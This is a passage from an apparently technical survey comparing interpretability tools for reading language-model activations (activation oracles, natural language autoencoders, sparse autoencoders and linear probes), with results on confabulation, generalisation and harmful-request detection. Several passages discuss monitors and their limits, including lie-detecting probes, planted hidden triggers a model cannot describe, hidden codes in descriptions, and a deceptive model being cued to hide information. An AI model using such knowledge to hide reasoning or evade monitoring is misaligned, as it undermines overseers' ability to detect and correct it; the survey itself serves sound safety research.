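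In practice, the questions need some preparation. For the secret-keeping tests, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts. Using one activation instead of the whole sequence helped noticeably on the secret-word game but hurt on most other tests. An investigator without known answers has no sure way to choose the wording or decide how many activations to use. The oracle can therefore be trained without labels for each question, but getting the best results from it can still depend on having some.

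### How a natural language autoencoder works

The people who build an oracle have to find cases where they already know something about what an activation contains. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need such cases because it uses the activation itself as the answer to be recovered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call its two models the activation verbalizer and the activation reconstructor.

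The verbalizer is a copy of the target model with a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces one token's vector in that prompt. The verbalizer then produces a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It processes the description inside its own fixed prompt. Multiplying the resulting activation at the last token by a learned matrix and adding a learned constant vector gives the reconstruction.

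Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the vector the reconstructor produces from the text alone.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It takes a fixed text and outputs a vector, so the software can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error, and adjust the weights accordingly. The same calculation fails for the verbalizer because its output is text. A tiny change in its weights makes some words slightly more probable, but the words it has already chosen stay the same, and so does the error.

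Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, letting it try several descriptions and rewarding the better ones. Suppose it writes four descriptions of one activation, and the reconstructions from them have squared errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.35, so training makes the two descriptions with below-average errors more probable and the other two less probable. The verbalizer and the part that reconstructs activations from its descriptions learn from each batch at the same time.

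If both parts start as plain copies of the target model, training is unstable. A model that has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word produces nonsense, which the reconstructor can't use to rebuild the activation. The developers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For example, one passage of Korean history stops at "Annals of the Jos", and the summary includes the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learns to produce such summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

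So the descriptions begin as imitations of one model's guesses about another model's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Later training can improve on the guesses, but its objective also penalises the verbalizer for moving too far from its warm-start behaviour, so the style of the summaries persists.

They measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

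FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always produced the mean activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If the average squared distance from activations to their mean is 0.5, and the average squared distance to their reconstructions is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished tools for three Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor.

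### What accurate reconstruction leaves open

A high FVE shows that a description contains enough information to recover most of the activation, but nothing in the loss requires the description to be understandable to a person. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers produced increasingly garbled text while their FVE rose. Readability comes from the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it.

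The loss does not require descriptions to be true, either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a text identifies an activation, which a false text can do. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so the reconstructor can learn any convention that the verbalizer follows. If the verbalizer described every activation from a legal contract as "a recipe" and used that phrase for nothing else, the reconstructor would learn to turn "a recipe" into a contract activation, and the error would be small.

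Chalnev independently built a similar tool. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked. Linear probes were still better than the tool at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by altering the descriptions before reconstructing the activations from them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only a little, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. These results are good evidence against a code in the word order or style. But the tests would not detect a code that consistently substitutes one meaning for another. If a contract were always described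 as a recipe, the French translation would still call it a recipe.

Editing a description and observing how the target model's output changes is a stronger check. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as a rhyme. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited versions back into activation vectors, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Editing a description unrelated to the model's plans would be unlikely to produce this result.

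In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus 4.6 more likely to give an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but point out that a representation of the instructions, or a leaning towards a certain output, would respond to the edit in the same way. The experiment is evidence that the description identifies what information is present, but it doesn't settle whether "belief" is the right word for that information.

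### Confabulation

Both kinds of explainer confabulate, producing fluent, specific statements that are false. For the couplet, the verbalizer's text included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. Investigators can catch that kind of error by checking the prompt, but they have nothing to compare with an invented statement about the model's reasoning.

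Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the verbalizer's statements about the input text against the text itself. Statements about general themes were right more often than names, quotations and other details. False statements were usually still related to the subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a particular set of annals that the passage did not mention. True statements were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes, give more weight to points that recur, and look for independent confirmation.

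Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and check them against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. This measure is strict, because a correct statement about what the explained model had inferred would count as unsupported if the text did not entail it. But many of the errors would also count as errors under a looser measure. For a sentence about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

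The same descriptions were still useful. When Lek and colleagues gave another language model only the description, it chose the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time and answered classification questions about the source text with 79 to 86% accuracy. The invented names suggest how a description can contain errors and still be useful. "Ellzell" is wrong, but it shares an ending with "Grizzell", so it may well help the reconstructor more than "a person's name" would. The loss favors a false detail that helps reconstruction over a true statement that is too vague to help as much.

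Lek and colleagues also tested whether descriptions convey more than the general topic. They compared the description of a sentence, such as "Alice lent Bob a book", with the description of a similarly worded sentence, such as "Bob lent Alice a book". Early in training, the right description made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the other description did. After a few hundred updates, the ratio had risen to between three and eleven.

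Studies disagree on whether more training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude tools stayed roughly flat as training continued. They had hoped it would fall, because deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Lek and colleagues retrained the tool on three open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages both increased as reconstruction improved. The studies used different target models and graders, so both results may be correct. Neither gives reason to expect that more training of the same kind will remove the problem.

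Lek and colleagues show mathematically that the loss has a further weakness. For example, an activation might be equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description might correctly narrow this to "left or right". The reconstructor must output one vector, and left and right average to zero, so its best expected squared error is 2 with or without the description. The verbalizer therefore receives no reward for true and useful information. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor cleans up a noisy copy of the activation, and ruling out up and down helps it do this. Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of confabulation but did not stop it.

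Activation oracles confabulate for a different reason, which is that they aren't trained to express doubt. Karvonen and colleagues concede that their oracles are poorly calibrated and usually give an answer even when the activation offers little support for one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could move the score by 10 percentage points in either direction. When they asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a fabricated explanation about making a brand name memorable.

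A question put to an oracle can also suggest the answer. One early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English, and the natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to the user as Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this is better evidence than a "yes" from an oracle asked whether the model took the user for a Russian, since the question's wording alone could lead the oracle to answer "yes". They add that nobody would have thought to ask. Unprompted descriptions do avoid this problem, but they are still open to the other sources of error, and a verbalizer that makes several claims about every token will sometimes be right by luck.

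### Scale and generality

Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce, a co-author of *LatentQA*, makes the broadest argument for explainers in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which responds to Nanda's case for starting with simple methods and to researchers who still want to reverse-engineer whole networks. Steinhardt agrees with Nanda that progress needs measurable tasks, but thinks Nanda's pragmatic approach gives too little attention to how networks build complicated representations out of simpler ones. Full reverse engineering addresses this, but it seems to Steinhardt very indirect and possibly unachievable.

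Steinhardt proposes letting an AI system interpret the network. Researchers would first find a task that nobody could do well without learning something important about the network's internals, such as predicting the effect of switching off certain neurons. They would then train an assistant on very many examples of that task, using a design that lets people extract what the assistant has learned. Running the target model shows whether a prediction was right, so the supply of training examples depends on computing power and hardly at all on human labelling. In machine learning, general methods that can use more computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human insight, and Steinhardt expects the same in interpretability.

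Transluce's main example is the predictive concept decoder (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Predictive Concept Decoders*), which consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compares each activation with a learned dictionary of 32,768 directions and keeps only the 16 strongest matches. The decoder, a language model, receives only those 16 concepts and a question. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions. The two parts are first trained together on ordinary web text to predict the 16 tokens that follow a passage from its activations. The decoder is then trained further on questions with known answers.

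The bottleneck lets an investigator check the decoder's explanations against the concepts the encoder selected. When Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful requests, it usually mentioned the user's safety, but in about half the cases the decoder gave legal liability as the reason. The encoder had selected a concept connected with legal matters in 48 of 50 cases. Huang and colleagues take this as independent support, but the support is modest because the concept's automatically generated description also mentions full stops and references to future events. A second case is more convincing. Asked about Llama's mistaken answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, the decoder mentioned dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake.

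There is fairly good evidence that explainers improve with scale over the ranges researchers have tried. In *LatentQA*, accuracy on the list of scientists rose from 12% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 88% with 3 billion and 92% with 8 billion. Karvonen and colleagues tested three groups of training data on several models and tasks, and the oracle trained on all three did best in ten of twelve combinations. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, they kept the total at 400,000 examples and replaced many of the labelled questions with the nearby-text task, which improved most scores. Increasing the total to the full million improved them again. This is encouraging because nearby text is the easiest kind of training data to produce.

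There are also signs that the benefits of more training are limited. The predictive concept decoder's concepts stopped becoming much easier to interpret between 72 and 144 million tokens of training text, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder allowed 50 active features overtook it. On one set of classification questions, the full course of reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's descriptions only from 83% to 86%. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, more autoencoder training beforehand did not reliably produce better oracles. On one test, oracles that started with two or three million examples of nearby-text prediction tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question.

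Like explainers, the lie-detecting probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues improved with more data. But more data makes a lie probe better at one task, detecting lies, while the same effort put into an explainer might improve its answers to thousands of questions, including some that nobody has asked yet.

### Expense and the missing mechanism

The generality of a natural language autoencoder requires extra computation every time someone uses it. The tool generates around 500 tokens for each activation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, describing the model's state at one token takes about 2 × 27 billion × 500, or 27 trillion, operations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, also rules out large-scale monitoring during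 training with the amount of computation the tool now needs.

Training takes a lot of compute too. The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B ran for a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start. That is more than six times the chip-hours Karvonen and colleagues needed for an oracle on a model two and a half times as large. Each Claude autoencoder also covers only one layer. In an audit of a model with a planted motive, the central concept appeared in explanations from an autoencoder for an earlier layer but not in those from autoencoders for a later layer.

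Simpler methods can do some of the work that explainers do. Karvonen and colleagues had a model describe the film *Her*, and found three errors among its fourteen factual details. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were actual errors. Asking the model follow-up questions about its own answer worked about as well. This was one informal example, but Nanda's rule of trying simple methods first would require comparisons like it.

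An explainer also doesn't show how it arrived at its answer. With a linear probe, anyone can inspect the weights and see how each entry of the activation contributes to the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given description. Karvonen and colleagues say their method gives up the means to study how the model computes its answers in exchange for a simple interface.

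An explainer has more capacity than a linear probe, so it may be more likely to report conclusions that it drew itself and the target model did not. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several clues about a user but has not combined them. An explainer trained to guess users' backgrounds might combine the clues itself and answer that the user is Irish. A linear probe could make the same mistake only if a weighted sum of the clues were enough to give that answer.

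An activation may also contain information that an explainer cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger planted in it may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other interpretability methods can detect it. They do not know how common such cases are.

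## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

A sparse autoencoder is also a general tool, but it produces numbers rather than sentences. This makes it easy to compare with a linear probe, because researchers can train the same kind of classifier on either its features or the raw activations, using the same labels. They have made this comparison on more than a hundred tasks, and the sparse autoencoder features have seldom done better.

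### How a sparse autoencoder works

Language models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, they represent each concept as its own direction in activation space, and these directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference when only a few concepts are active at once, but it makes individual dimensions hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated concepts.

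A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature values z:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc is a learned matrix, b_enc is a learned vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list is much longer than h and can have a million entries, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

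Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant vector. Training minimises a loss that Peng and colleagues write in this form:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature values, and λ sets how heavily. Suppose a dictionary has the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and h is (3, 4). The feature values 3, 4 and 0 rebuild h exactly, and so do 0, 0 and 5. If λ is 0.1, the first solution has a loss of 0.7 and the second 0.5, so training favours the second, which uses only one feature. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest values.

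The features start out without names. To name one, researchers usually show a language model some texts where the feature is strong and others where it is weak, and ask it what the first group has in common.

### Turning features into a detector

To detect a chosen property, a researcher still needs labelled examples. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Run the language model on each labelled text and encode the activation at the last token.
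2. For each feature, calculate its average value on the positive texts and on the negative texts, and take the difference.
3. Keep the k features with the largest differences, ignoring the sign.
4. Fit a logistic regression on those k values.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe is a linear probe that takes selected SAE features as input instead of the raw activation. It needs the same labels as an ordinary linear probe.

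A probe on 16 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features has much less room to fit accidents of a small sample than one with thousands of weights. If those features correspond to real concepts, it should also cope better with wrong labels and unfamiliar data. However, Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. An SAE probe can therefore outperform a probe on the original activation only if the encoder removes more noise than useful signal.

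### A quiver of arrows

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this hope in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some are simple, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically implies another. The test sets average 1,945 examples. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B and public sparse autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million features, and the core results held on Llama-3.1-8B.

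Kantamneni and colleagues built probes with k = 16, which are easy to inspect and might overfit less, and with k = 128, which performed better. They compared these probes with five methods that use the raw activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Selecting the best of many SAE probe variants by test score would bias the comparison in their favor. Suppose ten SAE probes and one linear probe all have a true AUC of 0.90, and the limited size of the test set adds independent random errors of about 0.02 to each score. The best of the ten SAE probes will then score about 0.93 on average, compared with 0.90 for the linear probe.

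Kantamneni and colleagues imagine a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods. For each task, the practitioner chooses the method with the highest AUC on validation data, and only that method's test score counts. The researchers run this procedure once with the five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added, then compare the two test scores. Luck on the validation data doesn't carry over to the test data, so adding more variants doesn't automatically raise the test score. A specialised method can still raise the average even if it is worse on most tasks, provided the validation data show when to use it.

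This procedure can't be used in two of the conditions. If some training labels are wrong, some validation labels are wrong too, and if the test data are of a new kind, the validation data don't represent them. In these two conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Outcome for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
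| Ample, balanced data | nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | quiver | best on validation data for 14 of 113 tasks; average test AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | quiver | no meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positives | quiver | no meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50% of labels flipped | one SAE probe against logistic regression | no meaningful gain at any level |
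| Unfamiliar data | 8 tasks with translated, altered or harder test texts | one SAE probe against logistic regression | often worse |

Under some conditions, SAE probes had the best validation score on as many as 40 datasets, but choosing them didn't improve test results on average.

The failure on unfamiliar data is the most damaging, because robustness was one of the main benefits researchers hoped for from sparse autoencoders. One task is to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature activated most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one, so it largely detected the English words rather than the concept.

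Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing features that seemed irrelevant to the task. OpenAI's o1 model ranked eight features by their descriptions, and they kept only the most relevant. This raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, which recovered only a small part of the loss.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they helped with a task that people outside the field care about. In a 2025 post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report an experiment on detecting requests with harmful intent. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks attached, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different collections with different jailbreaks. The test set also contained prompts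 that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new prompts. No single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could fit even the training set. An SAE probe with about 20 features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

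The linear probe had an AUC of 0.999, so sparse autoencoders could at best tie with it on this test. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activation ĥ instead of the original h, and the results help to explain why the sparse autoencoders lost. Using ĥ lowered the AUC by about 0.002 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on the new prompts, or 0.039 after the chat training. The sparse autoencoder had discarded information that mattered little on familiar data but more on the new prompts.

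The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. It based this on several disappointing projects, including Kantamneni and colleagues' study. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simpler methods on the AxBench benchmark, which Peng and colleagues summarise. Logistic regression on activations and prompting a language model were both better at detecting 500 concepts in synthetic texts.

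Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, disputed the inference in an exchange about the post. Marks argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder, with every feature readable and nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalise better. In Marks's view, the experiments test a separate claim, that classifiers do better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Marks would consider the test fairer if people used their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on.

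One of the post's authors replied that a close second place would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the dictionary lacks the right concept. Smith and colleagues leave open whether harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts, since it may depend on the judgement of whoever wrote the labels. The dispute matters little for choosing a detector today, because the linear probe worked better either way.

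### Results that favour sparse autoencoders

In 2024, an Anthropic team reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed linear probes on one dataset. The team used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of reading only the last token. This makes sense for features because a weapons feature that activates on one word in a long message may be enough for detection.

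Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. With last-token features, SAE probes had beaten the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooled features they beat last-token probes on 19.6%. But the pooled probes had the whole text to work with and their rivals had only one token, so the researchers added a rival that also reads every token:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ), where the weights aₜ are the softmax of q · hₜ

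Here hₜ is the activation at token t, the direction q determines how much each token counts, and v scores the tokens. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. With this attention-pooled probe available, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, likewise reports that throughout the project, promising results for sparse autoencoders disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

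Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, obtained better results at OpenAI. They used a version of GPT-4o and a dictionary of about half a million features to try to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and positive film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes outperformed ordinary last-token probes on most of these tasks. Film reviews were the exception when training data were scarce, probably because the last token already summarises the sentiment and the other tokens add noise.

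These results conflict less than they seem to. Tillman and Mossing didn't compare their SAE probes with an attention-pooled probe, so the SAE probes' advantage may come from using the whole text rather than from the features. Max-pooling or averaging the raw activations did not help, but neither method learns which tokens matter, as an attention-pooled probe does. On unfamiliar data, SAE probes transferred worse than last-token probes in two of four comparisons. They did poorly, as the "living room" feature had, when trained on English texts and tested on texts in other languages.

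Prompted probing was the strongest method in the study. The researchers put a question after the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and trained a linear probe on the last activation before the model would answer. According to them, the question leads the model to gather the relevant information at that position. Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie detectors, which read activations after an inserted question, rely on a similar effect.

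Prompted probes needed the fewest labelled examples, and in every comparison they matched or beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. With plentiful training data, SAE probes caught up, but combining the two methods added little. Prompted probing requires running the model over the text again, although a monitor that uses several questions can share most of that computation among them. Tillman and Mossing also warn that the question might cue a deceptive model to hide something, a risk that a probe on the original activations avoids.

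They therefore recommend prompted probing when extra computation is available at each use, and SAE probes when it isn't but the developer has the resources to train the dictionary. They concede that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matches or slightly outperforms their best methods.

One result from industry contradicts the usual finding on unfamiliar data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes SAE probes that detect personal information in the traffic of Rakuten's AI agents. The probes learned from synthetic examples and transferred to real data much better than other probes did. They performed about as well as language models acting as judges, at far lower cost. The result covers only one task, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it. But developers who cannot train on customers' messages often face the same shift from synthetic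 to real data, so the result gives them a good reason to consider SAE probes. Smith and colleagues note that SAE probes tend to do best on simple tasks for which the dictionary has one highly relevant feature, and detecting personal information may be such a task.

### Whether the dictionary contains the right features

A poor detection score could mean that either the features or the classifier built on them is wrong. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested the features more directly in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, by changing them and observing the effect on the model's answer.

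One of the benchmark's hypotheses is that a model answering a multiple-choice question first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is fourth in one question and second in another. The experimenters copy the features that supposedly encode position from the model's run on the second question into its run on the first. If the hypothesis and the choice of features are correct, the model should now answer the first question with the second letter. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

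On easy science questions, averaged over the layers of Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features scored 54%, plain entries of the activation scored 63%, and directions learned by a supervised method scored 76%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 55%, 69% and 74%. The supervised method's lead is unsurprising, since training fitted its directions to the hypothesis. The comparison between features and plain entries is more informative, because the same supervised procedure selected both. The two scored about the same on some other variables, including the continent a city is on (64% for features and 63% for entries in Gemma). The benchmark measures control over a model's behaviour, not detection, but its results give little support to the idea that the features are the units the model works with.

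Two papers examine whether the dictionary is the cause. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made 100-dimensional artificial activations by combining 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the concepts in them, especially rare ones that a safety monitor may need.

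Korznikov and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on real activations while holding part of each autoencoder at or near random values. These constrained versions scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones, and 0.87 against 0.90 on the readability of their features. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with almost any label. However, one constrained version let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which is a lot in a space where two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The experiment shows that a fairly good probing score is weak evidence that training has found the model's own concepts, but it doesn't show that training achieves nothing.

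In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that when concepts overlap, a linear probe cannot always isolate one of them, because it only computes a weighted sum. They estimate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes an activation vector with about 920 entries using a suitable non-linear method, and about 20,000 using a linear one. Activation vectors typically have about 4,000. A linear probe may work in training because the concept always appears with the same other concepts, and then fail when it appears with different ones.

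The alternative runs a separate search for each activation, instead of using an encoder, to find the few features that best reconstruct it. In simulations with the true dictionary, this gave about 97% accuracy on new combinations of concepts, even with 10,000 concepts. With a dictionary learned from the data and at most 500 concepts, it reached 92%, against 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it did worse than the probe. Replacing an ordinary sparse autoencoder's encoder with the same search hardly helped, because the autoencoder had learned the wrong directions.

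On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the new method averaged 95.79% accuracy, compared with 95.62% for the linear probe and 94.63% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. It beat the probe on six of the eight tasks, but its average lead of 0.17 percentage points is too small to matter to most users. All eight tests used familiar data, so the predicted advantage on new combinations remains untested on real models. The result suggests that the weakness is in current dictionaries rather than in the idea of reading activations through sparse features.

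### Discovery and spurious features

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these comparisons test the wrong task, since the tool's strength is discovery. Peng and colleagues cite, among other evidence, a method for generating hypotheses from labelled text. Given news headlines and their click counts, the method trains a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the features that predict clicks, and has a language model name them. Each named feature suggests a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or direct prompting, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva, who led that work, also co-authored the position paper by Peng and colleagues, so it isn't independent support.

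Errors also do less damage in this kind of work. If a feature misses half of the headlines about protests, a detector built on it misses them too. But a researcher who only wanted an idea from the feature can label the headlines for protest directly and check whether the pattern holds.

Sparse autoencoders can also help expose faults in training data, and even their critics found them useful for this. When Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the strongest seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could score well just by detecting questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before running its comparison, so the linear probe that won was trained on data that a sparse autoencoder had helped to clean.

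Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. One feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature repeatedly conflicted with the labels and was often right. A majority vote of three language models rejected 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, this feature was much more accurate than a linear probe trained on the original labels. Overall the two were about equally accurate, so the feature must have done somewhat worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

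Linear probes can also expose such faults, but this takes more work. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their human-or-machine probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The grammar probe also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. Sparse autoencoders still have a practical advantage, because public collections include descriptions of their features and because they split a pattern into several parts, while a probe gives a single score. But the descriptions need checking, since one feature that detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was described as responding to the names of researchers.

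Marks sees another use for sparse autoencoders in removing a known flaw when a developer has no data that isolates it. Marks and colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender-related features by hand, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, which Marks accepts as a sign that the task was easier than it had seemed.

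Anthropic now also uses sparse autoencoders for discovery. According to its *Circuits Updates* (2026), its researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, look for important active features, and then use some of those features as probes on other transcripts. This is difficult because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature values, many of them about syntax or particular words.

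In a preliminary experiment, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme trained a sparse autoencoder on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. For a turn in which a model wrongly claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the strongest features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. The averaged features were less useful for identifying the right turn among ten, with a success rate of 74% against 95% for the ordinary features, which often preserve particular words from the text.

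## Explainers against probes when labelled examples exist

When labelled examples are available, sparse autoencoder features seldom outperform a probe on the raw activations. Researchers have run fewer such tests on natural-language explainers. In the most direct one, Bauer and colleagues trained activation oracles on narrow detection tasks with known answers. The oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly outperformed them.

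The team had good reason to hope for a better result. It included the lead developer of the original activation oracle, and its other training changes did improve the tool.

### Better oracles, same ceiling

Bauer and colleagues made four changes to the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues. The most useful change was to the questions. In the LatentQA data, the questions are about an instruction in the prompt. Bauer and colleagues think the activations often don't contain the answer in a recoverable form, so these examples teach the oracle to guess or stay vague. They used questions about the target model's own reasoning instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from that part's activations, which are all the oracle receives.

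On AObench, the team's own collection of tests, this change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The other changes helped less:

- Replacing web text with the target model's own writing in the nearby-text task gave 0.274.
- Taking activations from about 62% of the way through the model, and from five neighbouring layers at once, added about 0.05.
- Doubling the strength with which the activation enters the oracle gave a small gain, mostly by reducing invented details.

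Together, the four changes reached 0.435. The gain from using several layers is uncertain, because in the conference version of the paper, multi-layer oracles had a lower training loss but did not do substantially better in later tests.

The team had first tried the more obvious approach of training the oracle on the detection task itself, using the labels that would train a probe as the correct answers. An oracle trained this way is in effect a very large non-linear probe that outputs words. It performed as well as linear probes but no better.

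Bauer and colleagues describe this as a very consistent observation, but they don't publish the scores task by task, so the size of the differences they judged insignificant is unknown. In the forum version of the paper, they say limited training data was probably the cause. That is plausible for some tasks, one of which has only 286 training examples, but less convincing for another, which has 46,160.

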